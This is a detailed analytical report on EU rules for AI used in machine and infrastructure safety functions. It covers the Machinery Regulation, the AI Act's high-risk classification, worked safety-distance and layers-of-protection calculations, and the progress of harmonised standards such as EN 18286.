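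A conveyor protects workers even when they are tired or distracted, while a warning works only if they remember it. Under the new regulation, designers must follow the same order, putting protective design ahead of warnings. The regulation also treats emergency stop buttons as a backup to other safeguards, so designers cannot use one in place of a fence.

ISO 10218 applies these principles to robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application. An arm without a gripper cannot do a specific job, so it is legally "partly completed machinery". The company that builds a robot cell is the manufacturer of the finished machine, even if it builds the cell for use in its own factory.

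The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share space with people. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because a light arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be deadly with a knife. People can work near a moving robot under three methods:

- **Hand-guided control.** The worker steers the arm directly, and it moves only while the worker holds down an enabling device.
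- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors track people, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. ISO/TS 15066 set the limit for a trapped hand at 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, and for the face at 65 newtons.

ISO is also revising ISO 12100, and the draft would allow other solutions where guards are impractical. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held on 27 April, France objected that this is incompatible with the regulation's requirement for physical barriers, and the group agreed that the draft needed work. The regulation requires guards for transmission parts such as belts and gears, but for the parts that do the actual work it also allows protective devices, such as scanners.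 The objection therefore need not prevent people from sharing space with robots.

### How far away a person has to be

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person walking towards it can touch it. The minimum distance between them is:

S = v(r + s) + ur + d + C + Z

Here *v* is the person's speed, *u* the robot's speed, *r* the time the system takes to react, *s* the time the robot takes to stop, and *d* the distance it covers while stopping. *C* allows for a hand or arm that gets closer before the sensor registers it, and *Z* for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

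Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption when the system does not measure walking speed, and the robot moves at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. Now suppose that a learned detector loses sight of the person for 0.3 seconds at the worst moment, so that the reaction time becomes 0.4 seconds:

| Part of the distance | Normal detection | With 0.3 seconds of misses |
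|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total, before adding C and Z | 0.89 m | 1.67 m |

The misses add 0.78 metres, or 88%. If the arm can reach 1 metre in every direction, the floor area that has to stay clear roughly doubles, from about 11 to 22 square metres.

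Each further tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the required distance, so the designer needs to know the longest gap in detection. A conventional safety scanner has a guaranteed maximum response time, but a learned detector has only a record of how long its gaps lasted in tests. The forklift's detector lost people for three frames or more several times an hour. A designer could allow for a full second of misses, but that would require about 3.5 metres, and at that distance a fence may be cheaper. As with the forklift, it is more practical to have a conventional scanner stop the robot and use the learned detector only to slow it early.

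### What the new regulation requires

Annex III of the regulation contains its safety requirements. Several apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying degrees of autonomy:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee arising as the behaviour evolves after sale.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
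- It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

Other requirements apply to every machine. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it is learning. A log must show which versions of the safety software were uploaded after the sale and must cover the five years after each upload.

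The ergonomic rules go further than the AI Act by requiring designers to try to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This counts against any robot cell whose safety depends on someone watching a screen all day. Designers must also consider psychological stress. An arm that always stops 90 cm from a worker's face may be stressful to work beside even if it never hurts anyone.

### Which machines need outside assessment

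Annex I of the regulation lists machines that need more scrutiny. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Their manufacturers must use a notified body. For a machine with a built-in system, the body assesses only that system.

Part B includes protective devices that detect people, whether or not the devices use AI. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need a notified body.

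Certificates issued under the 2006 directive stay valid until they expire, but the European Commission told the expert group that products must also meet any new requirements that apply to them. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

For most learned safety functions, developers train a network, freeze its parameters before sale and install the same version in every machine. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether Part A covers a network that no longer learns.

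Intertek (2025) argues that a network with frozen parameters still counts as self-evolving, because the risk comes from behaviour that nobody programmed and freezing the parameters does not make that behaviour easier to predict. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would benefit from a broad reading. *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French technical reference from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. A frozen network uses machine learning, but its behaviour is arguably not self-evolving.

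The wording favours the narrow reading. If all machine learning were self-evolving, the legislators would not have needed both "machine learning" and "self-evolving". Annex III's reference to hazards from an "intended evolution" during the machine's life also supports this reading, because a frozen network does not evolve.

But the narrow reading would leave Part A with almost nothing to cover. The regulation forbids a machine to change its own rules where this could create a hazard, and the technical report TR 5469 allows learning in service only for AI isolated from the safety function, so hardly anyone will sell a person detector that keeps learning in the factory. Courts are reluctant to adopt a reading that would deprive a provision of effect. One of the regulation's grounds for putting a product in Part A is also uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, which fits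 a frozen network well. The broad reading therefore seems more sensible to me as policy, though a court could adopt either.

The answer matters most for detectors that a robot maker builds into its own product:

| Person detector with a frozen model | If it counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Notified body (Part A) | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement (Part B) |
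| Built into a robot by the robot's maker | Notified body for the detector (Part A) | The maker assesses it, unless the robot is listed for another reason |

No harmonised machinery standard yet covers AI, so a detector sold separately will probably need assessment by a notified body on either reading. On the narrow reading, a robot maker could avoid outside assessment by developing its own detector instead of buying a certified one. Its detector would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, because Article 6(1) covers only products that need third-party assessment. The requirements that the Commission must add by 2028 would then not apply to it.

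The official guide to the regulation is supposed to help, but it will not be binding. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. The subgroup's leader had drafted a base text, and members were still discussing comments on it, with further meetings planned for June and July.

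### The move from Section A to Section B

In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under Section A, the Act's requirements would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Commission must now add them to Annex III of the machinery regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The additions must reflect the relevant requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, and those in Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 on quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

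The Commission must ensure protection "consistent with" the Act but does not have to copy the Act's wording, so it can improve on that wording. For example, it could turn the Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy into a limit on how long a detector may fail to detect a person.

The Act's protections for fundamental rights are harder to transfer to the machinery rules. The Commission may add only "health and safety requirements", which would include a rule that a detector must work equally well for workers with darker skin but might not include a rule against needless filming. The Act still applies directly to some of these systems. For example, if a robot's camera also evaluates how well people work, that use comes under Annex III, whichever section of Annex I covers machinery.

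The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by providers, whereas the machinery regulation lets each member state set its own penalties.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards or common specifications made under the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that complies with them is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. This is little help for now, because the only such standard published covers quality management. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission envisages a separate request for standards on AI in machinery.

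### What protects workers before August 2028

The new regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, stresses that the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full while the Commission prepares the additions. Employers also keep their duties under workplace safety law, and member states may set further rules on how people use machines.

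Moving machinery to Section B did not by itself remove any protection that workers would have had before August 2028, because the Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for all Annex I products to that date. That postponement delayed workers' protection by a year. The move creates a different risk. If the Commission misses its deadline for setting requirements for machinery, the Act's own requirements would not apply in their place.

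The move could even help workers in one way, because the Act's exemption for models already on the market does not cover requirements in machinery law. That law normally applies to each unit when it first goes on sale, so new units of old models would also have to meet the new requirements, unless the delegated acts include their own exemption.

### The argument over double regulation

Industry groups began objecting to the AI rules for machinery well before the move. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they complained that the meaning of "self-evolving" was unclear. According to IBF Solutions, the signatories include CECE, which represents makers of construction equipment. They pointed out that safety functions lie deep in a machine's architecture, so a manufacturer that misinterprets the term may have to redesign the machine.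 The Commission's separate work on high-risk AI under the Act added to the uncertainty. The groups asked for the duty to use a notified body to start at least 24 months after the official guide had clarified the term.

The Act and the machinery regulation also define "safety component" differently. A camera built into a robot can be a safety component under the Act, but under the regulation only a component sold independently can qualify. The regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. EUROGIP adds that, after the move, a manufacturer should not need separate assessments under the Act and machinery law.

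That last benefit is smaller than it sounds, because Section A already made the Act's requirements part of the assessment under the product law. Manufacturers also still face the nuisance of using two different definitions, because the machinery additions will apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

The trade unions opposed both the delay and the move. In its reply to the industry groups, ETUC called the wording on self-evolving behaviour clear and warned that a delay tied to an unfinished guide could last indefinitely. It added that notified bodies can demonstrate their competence on test models while standards are missing. ETUC is right about the delay, but its claim that the wording is clear is hard to accept when the experts writing the guide could not agree on it.

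Ståhl and Romani also argue against the move, using their example of a forklift whose AI failed to brake and nobody can find out why. In their view, workers need tested systems, traceable failures and effective oversight, which the Act would have required directly. They add that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

Their point about standards is sound, but they go too far in writing that the machinery regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It requires machines to record data on safety decisions for this kind of investigation, and ETUC's own earlier reply acknowledged that the regulation expressly addresses AI. The forklift example does expose two weaknesses in that requirement. The data are only for showing an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies, so the driver and the safety representative have no right to see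 them. And if a frozen model is not self-evolving, the forklift may not have to record its decisions.

The Omnibus kept the January 2027 start date, which industry groups had wanted to delay, and the two Part A entries on machine learning. A manufacturer could therefore need a notified body more than a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply.

### Progress on the delegated acts

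The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act by early December 2026. The April minutes predate the Omnibus and record only that negotiations were under way. Minutes from the next meeting, planned for 22 October, do not seem to be available.

According to the minutes, reviewers were comparing about 670 existing machinery standards with the new regulation's requirements, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard left a gap, for instance on AI safety. An existing standard may therefore still give a robot maker a presumption of compliance for guards and brakes, but not for a detector that uses machine learning.

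Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the new requirements by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it waited that long, manufacturers would have as little as four months to adapt machines that can take years to design. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to act well before then and to publish a timetable showing how it will carry over each safeguard.

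## AI in power, water, traffic and digital infrastructure

From 2 December 2027, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act apply to AI that protects infrastructure, without any further step by the European Commission. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, heating means district heating and cooling, water includes waste water, and digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and internet exchange points. The guidelines exclude oil and hydrogen networks and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations, though AI in a station's electrical equipment could be covered.

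### Protecting a network or running it

The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly than Article 3 defines safety components in general. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, these components directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". If the recital alone decided classification, an AI alarm on a water main would be high-risk, because water flows whether or not the alarm works. An AI controller that runs the pumps and valves would not be, because the network needs something to do that job.

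Legislators made this distinction deliberately. Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* describes members of the European Parliament working on a proposal to separate management systems from safety components. But the distinction does not match how dangerous a failure would be. The controller can cause a pressure surge that bursts the main if it shuts a large valve too quickly, while a failed alarm hurts nobody unless something else also goes wrong.

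The controller would therefore meet the failure test in Article 3(14). The July 2026 amendments strengthen that argument. They exclude optimisation and similar functions "for the purposes of this Regulation", so the exception in Article 6(1b) for dangerous failures should apply to Annex III too. Recitals can help a court interpret an article, but the Court of Justice does not let them override it.

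The better reading of Annex III is that a controller counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A supplier could argue that purpose is the only test, because the annex covers only AI "intended to be used" as a safety component. But Article 6(1) uses the same phrase for products, and there the European Commission also applies the failure test. It would be strange if the phrase covered the AI that optimises a household boiler but not the AI that runs the gas network supplying it.

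The Commission takes the narrower view in its draft. An AI system counts as a safety component of infrastructure "only if" it performs one of six safety functions: detecting danger, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission promised in a review of 22 May 2026 to monitor proposals to amend the law in line with the wider view, by extending point 2 to systems integral to reliability and continuity.

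The Commission will have to reconsider its narrow view when it updates the draft for Article 6(1b). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation, a month later than first announced and one day before the amendments appeared in the Official Journal.

Recital 55 also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission applies this exclusion only to infrastructure, so a program that protects a lift's controls from hackers could be a safety component, while one that protects a power grid could not. This difference makes sense as a way to avoid duplication, because EU cybersecurity law already applies to the grid. Danger does little to explain it, since hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015.

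### The Commission's examples

European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page sorts examples into those inside and outside point 2:

| Network | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Warning operators of a likely outage, as one precaution among several |
| Electricity | Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site | Forecasting demand, with safety handled separately |
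| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance, with independent safety systems |
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI | No example |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic without changing the lights |
| Data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Predicting network load |

Several of these are hard to reconcile. The two electricity systems in the first row both find anomalies and leave the decision to a person. The patrol robots are excluded because they only detect problems, but detection is the first of the Commission's six safety functions, and a pressure sensor also only detects. The draft guidelines exclude components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, although the cameras that guard a power site mainly serve to stop intruders.

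The Commission also excludes an AI system that forecasts imbalances on the grid. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but finds no direct link to harm. However, it includes a translation tool that helps control-room staff talk to drivers. A wrong translation could cause an accident only through what a person then does, and the same is true of harm from a wrong forecast.

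A more useful factor for providers to consider under the draft is whether a backup system would prevent the harm if the AI failed. This explains why the gas pipeline tool does not count as high-risk, but the factor needs to be applied with some care. If a site has two AI safeguards, each supplier could name the other's product as the backup, and neither would count as high-risk.

### Counting layers of protection

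Process engineers have a method for working out how much a site depends on each safeguard, called layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event begins, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

F = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

Consider­ing a gas storage vessel with the figures from the earlier SIL example, the overpressure rate is 0.1 a year and the tolerable burst rate is 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years. A relief valve, which opens by itself under pressure, fails 1 time in 100. The second safeguard is an AI system that is supposed to shut off the inflow, and its supplier claims that it fails only 1 time in 10. In this example, the vessel bursts whenever both fail.

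The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of whatever started the event. Suppose the AI uses the same pressure sensor as the ordinary controller, and half of all overpressures begin because this sensor reads too low and the controller lets in too much gas. The AI then receives a normal reading and misses every one of these events. It still misses 1 in 10 of the others, so its overall failure probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

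| Assumption about the AI | Calculation | Bursts a year | Average time between bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Independent, fails 1 time in 10 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Shares the controller's sensor | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.55 | 0.00055 | about 1,800 years |

Only the second row meets the operator's target. The third would miss it even with a better model, because an AI that made no mistakes of its own would still miss the half of events that begin with a sensor fault, and the vessel would burst once in 2,000 years. A design with a shared sensor could meet the target only if no more than about one overpressure in nine began with a sensor fault, and fitting a second sensor is likely to be cheaper than proving that.

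The claim of 1 in 10 is modest. It is the most that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, allows for an ordinary control system not designed to a safety integrity level. Showing it with 95% confidence takes 29 consecutive overpressures without a miss. A single vessel would take almost 300 years to have that many, so most would have to come from simulation or deliberate tests, which would have to include cases with faulty sensors.

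The same calculation could help settle whether the AI is high-risk. The relief valve alone leaves the vessel five times over the target. An operator that relies on the AI shutdown to close that gap is using it as a safety component, even though the supplier might call the valve a backup and argue otherwise under the draft guidelines.

AI that runs a plant can also make accidents more likely. Suppose an optimiser saves energy by keeping the vessel closer to its pressure limit, and overpressures rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. A burst becomes three times as likely, so every figure in the table triples, and the vessel misses its target even with an independent AI shutdown. The optimiser still doesn't meet the Commission's test for a safety component, because it doesn't protect anything.

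### What safety regulators advise

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging each use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They also stress the design of the surrounding system, because engineers have few accepted ways to predict how often an AI component will fail. For the gas vessel, this advice would favour relying on the valve and a conventional shutdown, with the AI as an additional layer. The paper is not binding and nuclear safety systems fall outside point 2, but the reasoning applies equally well to a gas network.

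In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners from countries including Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advised that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They also recommended sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access to that network.

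That second recommendation suits AI that gives advice, but AI that shuts off the gas has to be able to act. One way to reconcile the two is to give the AI a connection that accepts only the command "close the inlet". An attacker who took over the AI could then stop the gas but not raise the pressure. Stopping the gas can still cause harm, because homes go cold and some older appliances can leak when the supply returns. The operator therefore has to limit false shutdowns as well as missed ones.

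### What existing systems have achieved

Google has used AI to control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors and chooses the settings that it predicts will use the least energy. The local control system checks each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out, and operators can take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Under the draft guidelines this system would probably count as optimisation and fall outside point 2.

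In 2012, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University tested traffic lights that planned their own timing at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. They reported that travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. Under the Commission's traffic example, a similar AI system in Europe would be high-risk because it adjusts the lights. But signal controllers normally have a separate monitor that overrides the lights if conflicting directions both get a green, so bad timing is more likely to cause a queue than a crash. The case for treating the lights differently from Google's cooling is therefore weak.

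Neither project measured safety. Energy bills and journey times don't show how often an AI safeguard fails when needed, so they can't support a claim such as the 1 in 10 for the gas vessel.

### Assessment by the supplier alone

A supplier whose system does fall under point 2 has one more possible way out. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because it does only one of the following:

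- performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting documents into fixed categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and it seldom helps with infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that a system that directly protects a network does more than the supporting tasks the exemption covers. A tool that sorts photographs of pipes by location might meet the first condition, but it is hardly a safety component anyway. If it ranked the pipes by how urgently they needed repair, the Commission would regard that as a value judgement and refuse the exemption. Having a person approve the output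 would not by itself change this.

The supplier decides whether the exemption applies, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can review the decision and impose penalties if the supplier misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

Suppliers also assess the conformity of high-risk infrastructure AI themselves, without a notified body. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that outside certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, while other high-risk AI involves different kinds of risk. That is a good reason for letting suppliers assess software that sorts job applications, but it applies poorly to infrastructure because product certifiers understand dangers such as a burst pressure vessel. The Commission can later require notified bodies for these systems.

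The rule can also treat identical software differently. Under the amended Article 43(3), a system covered by both Annex III and a product law in Section A follows that law's procedure. A notified body may therefore examine the AI shutdown software if a manufacturer sells it as part of pressure equipment. If a software firm instead sells it separately as a tool for gas networks, and no product law covers it, no outside examination is required.

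*Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, also requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, but it exempts the critical infrastructure systems covered by point 2 of Annex III. This is probably because infrastructure AI mostly controls equipment and does not make decisions about individuals. But some of it affects people unequally. One of the Commission's traffic examples gives certain road users priority over others, and an AI that selects which districts lose power in a shortage could repeatedly select the poorest. The supplier must still consider such risks under Article 9, though it may know little about the districts.

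### Which operators count, and what they answer for

The draft guidelines classify AI as high-risk under point 2 only if the operator using it is a "critical entity". The term comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. The same AI shutdown system could therefore be high-risk at one gas company and not at another.

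This condition is doubtful. The Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers equipment and networks "necessary" for an essential service and does not mention whether a member state has designated the operator. People who live beside a small utility's gas vessel also face the same danger as those who live beside a large utility's, although the Commission's reading spares small utilities some work and an accident at one will usually affect fewer people.

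Suppliers also have to classify a system before they sell it, when they may not know which customers are critical entities. The Commission replies that suppliers can choose to meet the requirements for all customers, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without revealing its status. The contract option works if the customer knows to ask for compliance.

Under the directive, critical entities must themselves assess risks such as floods, sabotage and accidents at least every four years, and take measures to prevent disruption and recover from it. Data centres and other digital infrastructure are exempt from most of these duties because the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers them.

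NIS2 applies much more widely, to most medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, transport and water, and to every critical entity. Operators must manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers. Their senior managers have to approve the measures and can be held liable for breaches. Both directives also require operators to report serious incidents, usually within a day at first. For the gas vessel, the duties divide like this:

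| Task | Who answers for it | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Design, test and document the AI shutdown | AI supplier | AI Act |
| Follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee it | Gas company | AI Act |
| Protect the control network from attack, including through the AI | Gas company and its managers | NIS2 |
| Prepare for floods, sabotage and loss of supply | Gas company, if designated as critical | Resilience directive |

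Despite these duties, both parties could easily overlook the shared sensor. The supplier knows how often its model misses a rise in pressure but may never see the plant's wiring. The gas company, which knows the wiring, may put the brochure's figure of 1 in 10 straight into its calculation. The supplier should therefore state in its Article 13 instructions that the figure assumes a separate sensor. The gas company would then have to check the wiring before counting the AI as a layer of protection.

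## Harmonised standards and who checks compliance

The supplier of the AI shutdown for the gas vessel assesses its own product, so the criteria it uses matter a lot. It can interpret the Act's wording, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and be ready to defend that interpretation, or it can follow a harmonised standard, which turns legal requirements into technical ones.

### From a request to a presumption

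A standard goes through five stages before it has any legal effect under the Act. So far only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed them:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on particular legal requirements. It made its first request on AI in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025.
2. Experts write a draft. CEN and CENELEC, both private organisations, gave this work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and seven Commission officials observe without voting.
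3. The national bodies collect public comments and then vote on the final text. The draft of EN 18286 for public comment is dated October 2025, and the vote closed on 11 June 2026.
4. The Commission reviews the standard to see whether it reflects the law.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption.

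The European Commission described this procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. After a standard is cited, the Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Once a standard is cited, public authorities have to disprove the compliance of a supplier that follows it, according to the European Commission's page about AI standards. Suppose an inspector doubts the way the gas supplier approves software updates. If the supplier follows EN 18286, the inspector has to show that the procedure breaches Article 17. Otherwise, the supplier has to show that the procedure complies.

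An annex to each cited standard shows which of the Act's requirements its clauses cover, and the presumption of conformity applies only to those requirements. EN 18286 therefore creates no presumption that the shutdown works.

### Why existing safety standards do not count

A supplier may already follow IEC 61508 on electronic safety systems or ISO 13849 on machine controls. Both can provide useful evidence, but neither creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited them under that Act. The Commission cites standards separately for each law, so a standard cited under machinery law creates a presumption only for machinery requirements. CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full if it fits the law, so international origin does not rule a standard out.

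The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in its concept of risk and its overall objective. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, so an organisation can apply the definition to its own goals. A contract that makes the gas company pay for any explosion would then reduce the AI supplier's risk without reducing the danger to the people living next to the vessel, whom the Act is meant to protect.

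BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Neither standard covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data management, but an organisation can choose which to apply.

### The state of each standard

The Commission requested standards in ten areas. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality management standard as the first of a suite. In early December 2026 the main documents stood as follows, with "prEN" marking a draft:

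| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12, 13 and 14 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft |
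| Data | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | In preparation | 43 | Draft |

EN 18286 took about a year to get from public comment to citation. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited in the second half of 2027. Any draft that opened for comment after early December 2026 would not be cited by 2 December 2027, when the obligations for infrastructure begin. Suppliers also need time to apply a standard. A supplier that learned in September 2027 that it had to test for a particular sensor fault might need months to collect the data.

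An AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as long as its declaration of conformity covers them. This rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act before the EU wrote it into Article 42. A supplier of grid controllers may therefore not need prEN 18282 for cybersecurity, but it has no such alternative for accuracy or robustness.

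### What EN 18286 covers

Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for much of their work. The draft of EN 18286, in the edition issued by the Slovenian standards body SIST, has clauses on most of these areas, including the compliance strategy, staff responsibilities, design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and incident reports. In the draft, quality means compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers. An annex offers guidance on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

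For Article 11, the draft has a clause on product documentation that helps a supplier produce the technical file and keep it current, but a well-kept file can still contain a weak safety argument. The draft makes no other standard compulsory and discusses how to select technical specifications only in a non-binding annex, so the supplier still has to find its own specifications for accuracy, robustness and the other requirements.

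Suppose two firms sell AI shutdown systems for gas vessels. One tests each software release on 29 simulated overpressures and the other on 3,000. Both could meet a quality management standard's requirements for planning, running and recording tests, although passing all 3,000 simulations would rule out failure rates about a hundred times lower than passing all 29 would.

A medical device maker can add the requirements of EN 18286 to the quality system it already runs under ISO 13485. In July 2026 the European Union extended a simplified way of meeting Article 17 from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms, which can have up to 249 staff.

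### If every draft became a standard

Once published, the missing standards would still leave suppliers to make most of the difficult choices. When the European Commission reviews standards, it uses a checklist to look for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. It also prefers requirements on the product to requirements on the company that makes it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against this checklist, and the Commission reported problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

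More detailed drafting can fix only part of this. No single figure would suit every product, so the accuracy standard will probably leave the level to the provider, as the risk management draft does.

That would matter more once the presumption applied. If the accuracy standard required suppliers to choose a minimum level, justify it and test against it, one supplier could accept missing 1 overpressure in 10 and another 1 in 1,000, and both would be following the standard. An authority that considered 1 in 10 too lax would have to overcome the presumption that the product meets Article 15.

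The authority could argue that the presumption covers only what the standard regulates, so if the standard sets no minimum level, the presumption does not cover the level a supplier chooses. This seems the better view, because suppliers would otherwise gain legal protection for whatever level they chose. No court has ruled on the question, and the Commission could avoid it by stating this limit on the presumption when it cites the standard.

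Sector standards are the natural place to set numerical requirements. Article 40(2), as amended, requires the Commission to request joint standards "without undue delay". A manufacturer could use a joint standard to comply with both the Act and a product law in Annex I. Joint standards could also settle conflicts between the two sets of rules. For example, a general robustness standard might favour a detector that keeps working when the image is poor, while a machinery standard might require the machine to stop.

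Under the preamble, joint standards are expected to build on standards the Commission has already cited. Those cover only quality management, so the drafters have little to start from. The order also does not cover infrastructure, because Annex I lists product laws and infrastructure comes under Annex III. Nobody is therefore required to write the standard the gas supplier needs most, which would combine Article 15 with the process industry's rules on layers of protection.

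Joint standards would help makers of machines, who can already rely on the Act's general standards until machinery has its own. Car makers would gain less, because the presumption of conformity in Article 40 does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, and type approval depends on limits and tests in vehicle law.

### Publishing without a final vote

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for final comments before it went to the public. If the public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a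 formal vote.

More worryingly, when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. For example, a water company might point out that the robustness draft ignores sensors shared between the AI and the ordinary controller. JTC 21 could agree and still publish the draft unchanged. Once the Commission cited it, suppliers would gain a presumption of conformity from a standard with a known gap.

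CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as temporary and says the enquiry remains open to everyone. The Commission provides a further safeguard because it can decline to cite a flawed standard, but it has waited years for these standards and will be under pressure to accept them. It would be safer to resolve comments about safety before publication and leave only minor ones for the next version.

EN 18286 went to a formal vote anyway. In December 2026, it was still the only requested standard to have been published.

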